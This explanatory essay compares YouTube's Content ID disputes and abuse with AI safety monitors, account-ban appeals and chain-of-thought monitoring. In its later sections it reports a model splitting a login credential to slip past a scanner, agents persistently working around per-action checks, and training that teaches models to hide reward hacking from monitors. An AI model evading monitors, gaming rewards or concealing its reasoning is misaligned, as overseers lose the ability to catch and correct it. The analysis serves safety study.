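YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a good sign. When it published its first figures, in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), it emphasised that disputes were rare, especially for tools that detect copies automatically. In its later report, YouTube says the process gives uploaders "real recourse" because they win most disputes.

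EFF, the digital rights group, drew the opposite conclusion from the first figures. It argued that many creators don't dispute claims because they fear losing their channels to the resulting strikes. People who make videos for a living usually have no other platform with a comparable audience. One music reviewer told EFF about accepting every claim, and losing most or all of the direct income from the videos, because fighting could take months. Creators also complained that YouTube missed its own deadlines and had no helpline to sort out the delay.

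EFF's evidence comes from interviews with creators who were unhappy with Content ID, so it cannot show how common the fear of disputing a claim is. YouTube's figures cannot show this either, because they don't distinguish satisfied uploaders from frightened ones if neither group files a dispute. The few who do dispute could have a high success rate whether the others are satisfied or afraid.

YouTube's other copyright tools offer a limited comparison with Content ID. Anyone can request a video's removal through a public web form. In 2025, uploaders filed counter-notices against 9.9% of those removals, a little over 267,000 in all, which is about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. The rate is higher partly because the web form attracts worse requests. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube judged more than 6% of them to be likely false assertions of ownership, more than ten times the rate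 for its other removal tools.

But the quality of requests probably explains only part of the difference. In the second half of 2023, uploaders contested 7.5% of removals made through the web form, which is open to anyone, but only 1.8% and 1.5% of those made through two tools with restricted access. Since all three tools take videos down, the gap suggests that the web form's requests were worse. Yet uploaders still contested removals made through the restricted tools about four times as often as Content ID claims. They have more reason to fight a removal than a claim that leaves the video up. They also risk less by doing so, because a removal normally already carries a strike, whereas disputing a Content ID claim can lead to both a removal and a strike. This fits EFF's account, although other differences between the tools could also explain the gap.

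In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Rights holders presumably claim videos by hand when the software has not matched them, and those are likely to be harder cases, such as short extracts that might be fair use. The higher dispute rate therefore doesn't show that people make more mistakes than software.

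### Getting a person to look

A counter-notice is meant to take the dispute out of YouTube's hands, but for removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of counter-notices to the claimant and rejected 75.8%. It rejects those that lack legally required details, such as an address, or don't explain why the uploader may use the material. Uploaders commonly mistake crediting the copyright owner for having permission. Many of the rejections were therefore probably right, but most uploaders aren't lawyers, and one with a good case can be rejected for explaining it badly.

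Appeals can fail even when the facts seem simple. In October 2026, Media Nov Records, a company founded the year before, made a copyright claim on Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). "I can't get in touch with a human being," she told Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*. The company had ignored her, but it dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's publication, 404 Media.

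Other creators have tried to use publicity in the same way. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos in which creators challenge claims in public and criticise YouTube's system. Publicity can work for someone with a large audience or a story that interests a journalist, but it does nothing for most of the people who leave claims undisputed.

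### An experiment with an outside arbiter

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested whether more people would object if someone independent decided the dispute. They ran the experiment in a laboratory at Tilburg University with 148 social science students. One player acted as a platform and the other as a person whose content the platform might remove, though the instructions never mentioned platforms or copyright.

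The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" stood for taking content down, and "no" for keeping it up. Half the mazes had solutions, so a player who guessed would have been right about half of their takedowns on average. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, to reflect that people usually know their own material better than the platform does.

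Each player began a round with 10 tokens. A takedown took 4 from the creator, whether or not it was correct. The platform lost nothing directly from a wrongful takedown, but each time it wrongly kept something up, its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. This imitates a law that punishes platforms for wrongly keeping content up but not for wrongly removing it.

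The creator could pay 2 tokens to complain. The complaint had a 25% chance of taking effect, in which case the platform lost a token unless it changed its answer. Even if the platform changed its answer every time a complaint took effect, complaining would lose the creator 1 token on average, because it cost 2 tokens and had a 25% chance of recovering 4.

Creators learned to complain less. They filed complaints against 20% of takedowns in the first 15 rounds, and against 12% in the last 15 rounds of the groups that never got an arbiter. Platforms learned to take content down when in doubt. Their share of wrong decisions rose from 28% to 42%, and 72% of the later mistakes were wrongful takedowns. In those last rounds, seven complaints took effect, and only one led the platform to reverse its decision.

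Other groups played their last rounds with an outside arbiter. If a creator's complaint failed, they could pay 5 more tokens to take the case to the arbiter. A creator who won got back the 4 tokens lost in the takedown plus 8 in compensation, and the platform had to pay for its mistake. A creator who lost forfeited the fee.

| Last 15 rounds | Without arbiter | With arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that drew a complaint | 12% | 44% |
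| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of all first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Cases decided correctly in the end | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

The arbiter made platforms less inclined to remove content, but it did not clearly make their decisions more accurate. Their first decisions were wrong 37% of the time with the arbiter and 42% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On easy mazes they did improve, with 74% of first decisions correct, compared with 61% without the arbiter. On difficult mazes they did not (55% with the arbiter and 56% without). Having to pay for mistakes gives a platform a reason to look harder, but that doesn't help if the question is too difficult to answer in 15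 seconds.

Most of the gain in final accuracy came from the arbiter's rulings. Creators took 90 of the 97 eligible cases to the arbiter and won 58. Fiala and Husovec had programmed the arbiter never to make a mistake, so its rulings could only improve accuracy. A real arbiter would get some cases wrong, particularly those that depend on fair use. The rise in complaints from 12% to 44% is more informative, because the experiment's design did not guarantee it so directly. It suggests that people stay silent partly because they expect to be ignored.

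The experiment provides less evidence about the other reasons uploaders stay silent. Fiala and Husovec list three: the content may not be worth the trouble, uploaders may assume that the platform knows the law better, and they may fear retaliation. If EFF is right that creators mainly fear strikes, an arbiter would not help much unless YouTube also stopped honest disputes from leading to strikes. The game also left out the rights holder, who judges the first stages of a Content ID dispute.

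### Europe's dispute bodies

The EU has since created a similar system through the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Fiala and Husovec pointed out that the proposed act would have made platforms accept binding decisions from certified outside bodies and reimburse users who won. Under Article 21 of the final act, passed in 2022, platforms must still reimburse users who win, but the decisions are not binding, so a platform can lose and still leave the content down.

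The fees also differ from those in the experiment. A Tilburg student who took a weak case to the arbiter lost 5 tokens, whereas European users pay little or nothing and normally don't have to cover the platform's costs if they lose. This should bring in people who could not afford to risk losing a fee. But it also weakens the platform's incentive to decide correctly, because the platform may have to pay the dispute body's fees even when its decision was right. Accurate decisions save it money mainly if they lead users to bring fewer cases.

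### When the user can overrule the monitor

A person using an AI agent can often get an answer about a flag faster than an uploader can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a trajectory monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. At the time, only OpenAI staff could use the model. OpenAI had suspended access after the model took unapproved actions, and restored it after adding the monitor.

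The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or by OpenAI's safety rules. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made the model's actions and the monitor's interventions easier to see, since users would need that information to judge the alarm.

Pausing an agent until its user responds avoids the delay of a Content ID dispute and leaves far fewer flags unanswered. An uploader who does nothing still has a video on YouTube, usually with somebody else's advertisements on it. If the user of a paused agent does nothing, the work stops, so anyone who wants the result has to respond. If OpenAI counted how often users let the model continue, it would have a user's opinion on nearly every flag, whereas YouTube has an uploader's opinion on about one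 claim in 200.

Under Content ID, the claimant reviews the dispute and may profit from keeping the claim, so wrongful flags tend to stand. With OpenAI's monitor, the decision goes to the user, who wants the job finished and therefore tends to override correct flags too. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. A user who is told the specific reason a monitor stopped the session may be more careful, but OpenAI does not report how often users continued or how often they were right to.

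The user may also be the wrong person to ask. If an agent is about to cancel a colleague's computing jobs, the user can approve it, but the colleague bears the loss. The fair person to ask is the colleague, or an administrator responsible for both. A user's override makes most sense when the user would also suffer from a mistake.

OpenAI says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. Quick overrides make a cautious start easier to accept because a false alarm delays a user by only a few minutes. But if most alarms are false, users may get into the habit of clicking "continue".

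An agent that was blocked can try again, which is useful when it finds a safer way to do the job, as Claude Code often does. But unlike an uploader who appeals a copyright claim, the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone that the block was wrong. It only has to get past the detector. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to add its monitor, a scanner blocked the model for using a login credential, and the model split the credential into pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it.

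### Appeals against account bans

AI developers have one procedure that resembles a copyright appeal. When Anthropic bans an account for breaking its rules, the owner can log in to it and fill out a form to request a review. Classifiers built from Anthropic's Claude models do much of the detection, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table compares these figures with those from an earlier period, taken from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and with Content ID. The percentages for the bans are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

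| | Content ID claims, 2025 | Anthropic bans, July–December 2024 | Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2.5 billion | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Share contested | 0.51% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Share of contests that succeeded | 67% | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Share of all decisions reversed | 0.35% | 0.14% | 0.37% |

In the latest figures, Anthropic reversed almost exactly the same share of its decisions as rights holders did on YouTube. Banned users were about seven times as likely to object as uploaders, but their objections were about a sixth as likely to succeed. The figures don't show how often either system makes mistakes, so the similar shares don't mean that the two make mistakes equally often.

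The procedures explain some of the difference. An uploader wins if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. Anthropic tells banned users that it will reply as soon as it can, and an unanswered appeal may leave the account closed. People also have more reason to appeal when they have lost an account than when they have lost some advertising income. But many of the 11.4 million accounts may have belonged to spammers or fraudsters who would rather open a new account than appeal.

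If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as Anthropic found the appealed ones to be, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months, not just the 42,000 whose bans it reversed. That estimate is probably much too high, because innocent users are more likely to appeal, but there could still be far more wrongful bans than reversals.

The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans has more than doubled since late 2024. One possible explanation is that the bans have become less accurate. Their number has grown quickly since the second half of 2025, when there were 1.45 million, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If Anthropic lowered its threshold to ban more accounts, we would expect more mistakes, as happened when YouTube removed videos without human review in 2020. But Anthropic may also have become more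 generous in deciding appeals, or the mix of bans may have changed. The 2025 edition described bans for breaking the usage policy, whereas the newer ones also mention the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. A user banned over location might be able to prove their case with a document, which is harder for someone accused of misuse.

Appeals at Anthropic don't go to an independent reviewer either, because the Safeguards team that designs the detection systems also looks into the appeals. The team has less reason than a record label to defend a mistake, since Anthropic loses a customer when it wrongly bans one and earns nothing from the ban. But people who wrote a rule may struggle to see that the rule is the problem. The outside dispute bodies under Europe's Digital Services Act could partly help, but Anthropic says the act covers only some features of its Claude.ai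 service.

### Who objects when an agent runs alone?

A user who is banned knows about it, but a user whose agent is blocked from taking one action in the middle of a long job may never find out. If the agent then finds a worse way to do the job, the user sees a slow program or an incomplete report and has no particular reason to suspect the monitor. Fiala and Husovec note a similar gap in copyright enforcement, where some platforms have removed content without telling the person who posted it.

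A pause is easier to notice, but the agent then has to wait for someone to respond, perhaps for a whole weekend. A company could let whoever is on call decide. That person would answer faster than the user but would know less about what the user wanted, which is often what the dispute is about.

The agent is the only party that is always present and knows what it was trying to do. It could file an objection, but letting the objection lift the block would defeat the purpose of the monitor. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from what its classifier reads for this reason. An objection could still be useful if it had no immediate effect. The agent could record which action the monitor blocked, which instruction seemed to permit it and what it did instead. When the user returned, they could check the record against their original request and use it to dispute the flag, though by then the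 agent might have spent the night building on its second choice.

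## How do the monitored adapt to detection?

Few uploaders dispute a Content ID claim, but some change what they upload to avoid another claim. They may deliberately evade the detector by disguising material, or censor themselves by giving up something lawful that it might flag. AI models can also adapt without intending to, because training can change a model so that its monitor catches less.

### Altered copies and looser matching

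A copy that sounds much the same to a listener can still have a different fingerprint. *Adversarial attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) describes altering pieces of music to exploit this weakness. Once the changes were large enough, the altered music got past both Content ID and AudioTag, a music recognition service. Earlier work had shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a machine-learning system give a completely different answer, and the paper argues that copyright detectors are especially vulnerable.

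Their proof of concept doesn't show what share of altered copies would have got through, and YouTube has had seven years since then to improve its software. The nearest later evidence comes from the Content ID audit. When Arnórsson and colleagues altered recordings to bring out claims on the compositions, Content ID still claimed 29% of the recordings after every change. The changes probably didn't work on all of the other 71%, because some of those recordings may never have been in the database. The researchers also had no audience to please, whereas an uploader who wants viewers can't spoil the music too much.

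An operator can respond to evasion by accepting looser matches, but this produces more false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software scores the difference between two fingerprints from 0 to 100 and flags anything below 10. An exact copy scores 2 and an altered copy scores 25, so raising the limit to 30 catches both. But if another pianist's performance of the same piece scores 28, the filter now wrongly flags hers too, because the limit was raised to catch someone else's evasion.

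Outsiders can't see where YouTube sets its threshold for a match, so they can't tell whether evasion led to mistakes like the claim on Lisitsa's Bach. Better software could catch altered copies without confusing two pianists, but the audit's classical results suggest Content ID can't do this yet.

Anthropic was more open about making a similar trade when it tightened Fable 5's safeguards after the Amazon bypass.

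### What creators believe about the filter

Uploaders can't see how Content ID makes its decisions, so they share what they have learned. *Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021) analysed 144 YouTube videos from 2017 to 2019 in which creators discussed copyright enforcement. The channels ranged from fewer than 1,000 subscribers to more than 100 million. Creators offered theories about how enforcement works in 84 of the videos and recommended ways to avoid or handle claims in 61.

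Some creators believed that Content ID only claims clips longer than 20 seconds, and advised others to keep theirs shorter. Others thought much shorter clips could trigger it. The music producer TheFatRat suspected that Universal had built its own software to find clips of less than five seconds. Kaye and Gray did not test these theories, some of which contradict each other.

Contradictory rules could easily survive. A creator who uses 15 seconds of a song without getting a claim may tell viewers that the 20-second rule works, when in fact the label never registered the song. Another creator gets a claim on a 10-second clip and concludes the opposite. Neither can check, because YouTube doesn't reveal which recordings are in its database. Content ID misses so much independent music that creators must often avoid claims for reasons unrelated to their precautions.

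The 20-second rule also mixes up what the software will detect with what the law allows. US law sets no number of seconds below which copying is automatically fair. Germany's 15-second limit for very short extracts is more useful to a creator because it is written into the law, along with its other conditions.

Some theories concerned the people making claims rather than the software. One creator received a manual claim from Universal on a video that mentioned Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" but played none of it, and suspected that the claimant had never watched the video. A viewer who believed this might avoid even naming a song. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* cites research linking problems with content moderation to conspiracy theories about how platforms operate and to people speaking less freely.

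### Honest evaders and self-censorship

Eight of the videos in Kaye and Gray's sample recommended disguising copied material so that software or human claimants wouldn't recognise it. One creator called this civil disobedience, an attempt to "put the fair back in fair use". If a filter doesn't account for fair use, someone with a lawful video may have to hide the music in it, using the same methods as a pirate. Frequent false alarms therefore give honest people a reason to learn evasion, and the operator can't assume that everyone who evades the filter is guilty. Likewise, if a patient's question about surviving cancer makes Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model, the patient will probably reword it, and so will an attacker whose request was dangerous.

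Other creators gave in. Twelve videos recommended cutting out or replacing the claimed part of a work, whether or not the claim was valid. One creator replaced a song with a comic version in their own voice. Six videos recommended not trying to earn advertising money on YouTube at all. Kaye and Gray conclude that creators typically edit or manipulate their material and, where possible, avoid copyrighted works entirely, even for uses that copyright law permits.

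EFF interviewed three creators for a white paper on Content ID. All three made substantial creative decisions based on the filter because they couldn't risk losing their accounts.

This is good evidence that self-censorship happens, but it doesn't show how often. Kaye and Gray searched for phrases such as "copyright strike", so they were bound to find creators with copyright trouble, and EFF was campaigning against filters. Most of the advice in Kaye and Gray's sample was about what to do after a claim, and their count of strategies has no category for leaving lawful material out from the start. But a creator who drops a song while planning a video leaves no trace on YouTube, so self-censorship would be hard to count even if it were very common.

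Self-censorship can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose creators upload 1,000 lawful videos a month and the filter wrongly flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. If the creators of 80 of those flagged videos stop making similar ones, the next month the filter will wrongly flag 20 of the remaining 920, or about 2%. The false positive rate has fallen because creators uploaded 80 fewer lawful videos, although the filter itself has not improved.

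The Content ID audit avoided this problem because the researchers chose the uploads themselves and didn't care whether those uploads drew claims. An AI developer would run into it if it measured false alarms only on its users' real requests. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June no longer send it the questions it would wrongly flag, which makes the classifier look better.

Creators would rely less on folklore if they had clearer information. In 2019, YouTube began showing them which part of a video a claim was about, and creators in four of the sampled videos acknowledged this as an improvement. But it also shows evaders which part to alter, much as Anthropic feared that making a safeguard visible would help people probe it.

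### Why OpenAI began judging whole trajectories

AI agents can also evade a check on purpose, at least in the sense that they recognise an obstacle and look for a way past it. OpenAI found that a long-running model it was using internally had worked around checks that judged one action at a time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

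Persistence makes a small miss rate much more serious. Suppose a check misses 1% of forbidden actions and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3% for three attempts, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. An agent that works for days has time to make a hundred attempts, and it may do better than this because it can learn from each refusal. Claude Code's rule of pausing after repeated blocks therefore guards against persistence as well as helping with false alarms.

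Limiting the number of blocks doesn't help if the monitor never blocks anything. Ten purchases can each stay within a spending limit and still add up to far more than the user wanted to spend. OpenAI concluded that checking whether each action is allowed was no longer enough, and that a monitor must also consider where the whole sequence of actions is leading. This kind of monitor, called a trajectory monitor, can also take into account attempts that another safeguard refused.

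OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not try the same thing again in a replay. The test also provides little evidence about workarounds that the model had not yet tried when OpenAI built the system.

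Some of what looks like evasion may be forgetting. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within their limits for longer. But in one case, a model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get around a check, so forgetting does not explain every workaround.

### How training can hide misbehaviour

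A model that writes down its plan to get around a check is easy to catch if a monitor reads its chain of thought. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of a more capable coding agent for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught it much more reliably than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

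A model could defeat this kind of monitor by disguising its reasoning, but most models don't seem to be good at that. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

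Training can have the same effect without any such skill. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader reads the model's reasoning and deducts points for shortcuts it finds there, the model can score higher either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, since the grader scores an unmentioned shortcut the same as good work.

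A simplified formula shows how this plays out. When training also discourages the model from straying too far from its starting point, the share of attempts that end up showing a given behaviour is proportional to

share before training × e^(*k* × reward)

where *k* is how strongly training favours reward. In the invented example below, *k* is 5. A shortcut always earns 1.0, but the grader takes off 0.8 if the reasoning mentions it. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average because some honest attempts fail.

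| Behaviour | Share before training | Average reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 80% | 0.6 | 82.3% |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 18% | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 2% | 1.0 | 15.2% |

Shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning fall by 86%, but it still takes a shortcut in about 18% of its attempts, down from 20%. A developer who relied on the chain of thought would therefore miss most of the remaining shortcuts and think that the penalty had almost solved the problem. The penalty did help, since without it the same formula gives shortcuts in about 65% of attempts.

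In this example, a few attempts happened to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, and training made such attempts more common. The model didn't need to plan a deception. Copyright enforcement may have a similar but weaker effect on YouTube as a whole. Channels that lose their income to claims have less reason to keep uploading, so the surviving channels will tend to be those the filter doesn't flag, even if no creator changes a video.

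### Google's accidental penalty

Google has reported a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the detailed results.

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

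If hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number that the model openly discussed would have fallen by only about 10%, not 61%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have committed 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, so unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A developer that counted suspicious terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

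In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Small runs can't show how large the effect would be in one of Google's main models, but the change went in the direction the theory predicts. Google could notice the change only because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

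### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI made a related mistake while training several recent models, but found no clear sign of damage. Some of its graders had access to the models' reasoning when they scored attempts. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to detect such errors and running it on past training. It then published an account, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had seen an early draft, responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

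OpenAI relied on two main pieces of evidence. It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a general score for how well a monitor could use the models' reasoning, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score was unaffected. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

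Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. But it pointed out that the tests could have missed a change in something rare. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts anyway, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

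In Redwood's example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those. The penalty would apply to about 15 attempts per million (0.1% of 1.5%). Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its general score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

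Even 15 attempts in a million could teach a model something, because the total amount of training is enormous. Redwood suggests that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If 1.5% of those were in affected attempts and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of them, the penalty would have applied to about 1.5 billion tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true scale, which the company treats as commercially sensitive.

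OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of its released models had. The pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties but wanted the same experiments run on rare mentions of bad intentions, which might respond differently.

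Even in Redwood's example, the model would probably reveal a damaging action in its reasoning while planning it, so a monitor could still stop the action. But the developer would lose an earlier warning that the model had a dangerous goal, and might train later models on its outputs without knowing about that goal.

### Why did Google and OpenAI get different results?

The kind of pressure most likely explains the difference. In Google's run, a penalty for shortcuts applied directly to the reasoning, so mentioning a shortcut there could lower the model's score every time. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning, but it apparently had little effect on the scores they gave. The amount of pressure also differed, since OpenAI's affected grader scored only a small share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. But Google's run was small, so it seems direct pressure can have an effect without a huge amount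 of training.

The two companies also measured different things. Google counted how often the model didn't mention the behaviour that the penalty targeted. OpenAI used a general score, which would be less likely to detect a change confined to one kind of behaviour. The models may also differ. Cheng reports that Gemini models tend to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and a model with more control might be easier to train not to mention the penalised behaviour. This last explanation is a guess, because nobody has published an experiment that applies the same penalty to both companies' models.

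Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is a higher percentage than OpenAI's, but exposure matters only if it changes the scores, so the percentages alone don't show which company's models were affected more.

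Keeping graders away from the reasoning wouldn't fully solve the problem. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model may pick up unreliable reasoning from an older one whose outputs it learns from. It thinks either effect could matter more than OpenAI's accident. A developer can also favour models that don't mention their shortcuts without using the monitor in training. If it tests ten versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning raises the fewest alarms, that version may be the most honest or may just mention its shortcuts least. The developer would have to check the model's work directly to find out, as Google did.

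## Who abuses automated enforcement, and could AI monitors be abused too?

A pirate disguises a song to keep Content ID from flagging it. Other people want an enforcement system to act so they can take someone's money, silence a critic or damage a rival. This is strategic abuse, and better detection does little to stop it, because the software may match a song perfectly while the person who registered it is lying about owning it.

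### Royalties from 50,000 songs

From 2017 until at least April 2021, Jose Teran and Webster Batista collected YouTube royalties on songs they did not own. Their company, MediaMuv, had no direct access to Content ID, so it worked through an intermediary that did. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021), the pair told both YouTube and the intermediary that they owned the music, and sometimes supported this with documents forged to look like they came from the artists. Content ID could then find videos that used the songs and direct the advertising money to MediaMuv.

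Teran admitted to falsely claiming more than 50,000 titles, and the two men received about $23.4 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). That averages less than $470 a song over about four years. Many musicians would not notice such a loss, especially if they had never registered the song with Content ID and so had never received money from it. When Arnórsson and colleagues later tested the system, about half of the recordings from independent labels drew no claim. Such gaps leave musicians unpaid and allow a thief to register their songs first.

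Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, built the case. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first alerted the investigators. Radio X's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022) quotes an acquaintance who noticed the pair's sudden wealth and wondered whether they had won the lottery.

Both men pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. Hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution, and the court ordered the men to repay $3.3 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what they took.

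### Copyright strikes for ransom

Anyone can fill in YouTube's form for takedown notices, even without access to Content ID. YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) alleges that in January 2019 Christopher Brady used false identities to claim copyright in four videos by two Minecraft video creators, and linked to other copies as "proof" that he had created the originals. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels copyright strikes.

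Brady then wrote to one of the creators, who used the name ObbyRaidz, and offered to cancel the strikes for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. If ObbyRaidz refused, Brady would file for a third strike, which is generally enough for YouTube to close a channel. He asked the other creator for $300, or $200 in bitcoin.

Paying such a small ransom could be sensible. If a channel earned $2,000 a year and its owner saw a 10% chance of losing it, the expected loss in the first year alone would be $200. YouTube had designed the strike system to deter infringers, but it also made the threat credible.

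A creator can dispute a notice by filing a counter-notice, but YouTube forwards the creator's name and address to whoever sent the notice. In the summer of 2019, Brady sent four notices against a third creator, who filed a counter-notice on July 4. Six days later, the creator reported a swatting, a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady had used the address from the counter-notice.

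YouTube traced at least two dozen false notices and 15 online identities to Brady. It learned of the extortion only when the first two creators described it in public. It then restored their videos and removed the strikes. The lawsuit ended within two months. Brady apologised, admitted to sending dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000, according to EFF (2019). He also accepted a ban on sending false notices and on hiding his identity from Google's services, under YouTube's *Stipulation for Entry of Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2019). These documents do not show that he admitted to the swatting.

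### Removing a competitor's shop from Google

A business can also profit from false notices that make a rival harder to find. Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, of using at least 65 Google accounts to file false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Most of the targets seem to have been online shops selling printed T-shirts, and the men appeared to be connected with competing shops. Google suspected their notices against another half a million addresses were also false.

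The notices were crude. The senders claimed at various times to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, and some gave their company's name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Google removed many of the pages anyway. It argues that it often has to rely on senders' sworn statements, because it could lose its legal protection if it does not act quickly on a notice that contains the required elements. Still, a simple check of the company name would have caught some of the notices.

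One Google customer had more than 35,000 web addresses reported between August and December 2022. Its traffic fell during the holiday shopping season, and it and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before Google restored everything. Google estimated its own loss at $2 million to $3 million.

At the time, Google was receiving notices against more than 600 million addresses a year. Even if all 117,000 false reports had arrived in a single year, they would have been only about 0.02% of the total. They would barely have changed the average error rate, because the harm was concentrated on a few deliberately targeted businesses.

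The defendants never responded to the lawsuit, so no court tested Google's evidence at trial. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment and permanently barred the two men from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. The ban will be difficult to enforce against people abroad who used fake names.

### Removing news stories

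To get a news story taken down, an abuser can copy it to another website, backdate the copy and accuse the real publisher of copying. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the public takedown-notice database Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that used this method and appeared to be attempts at abuse.

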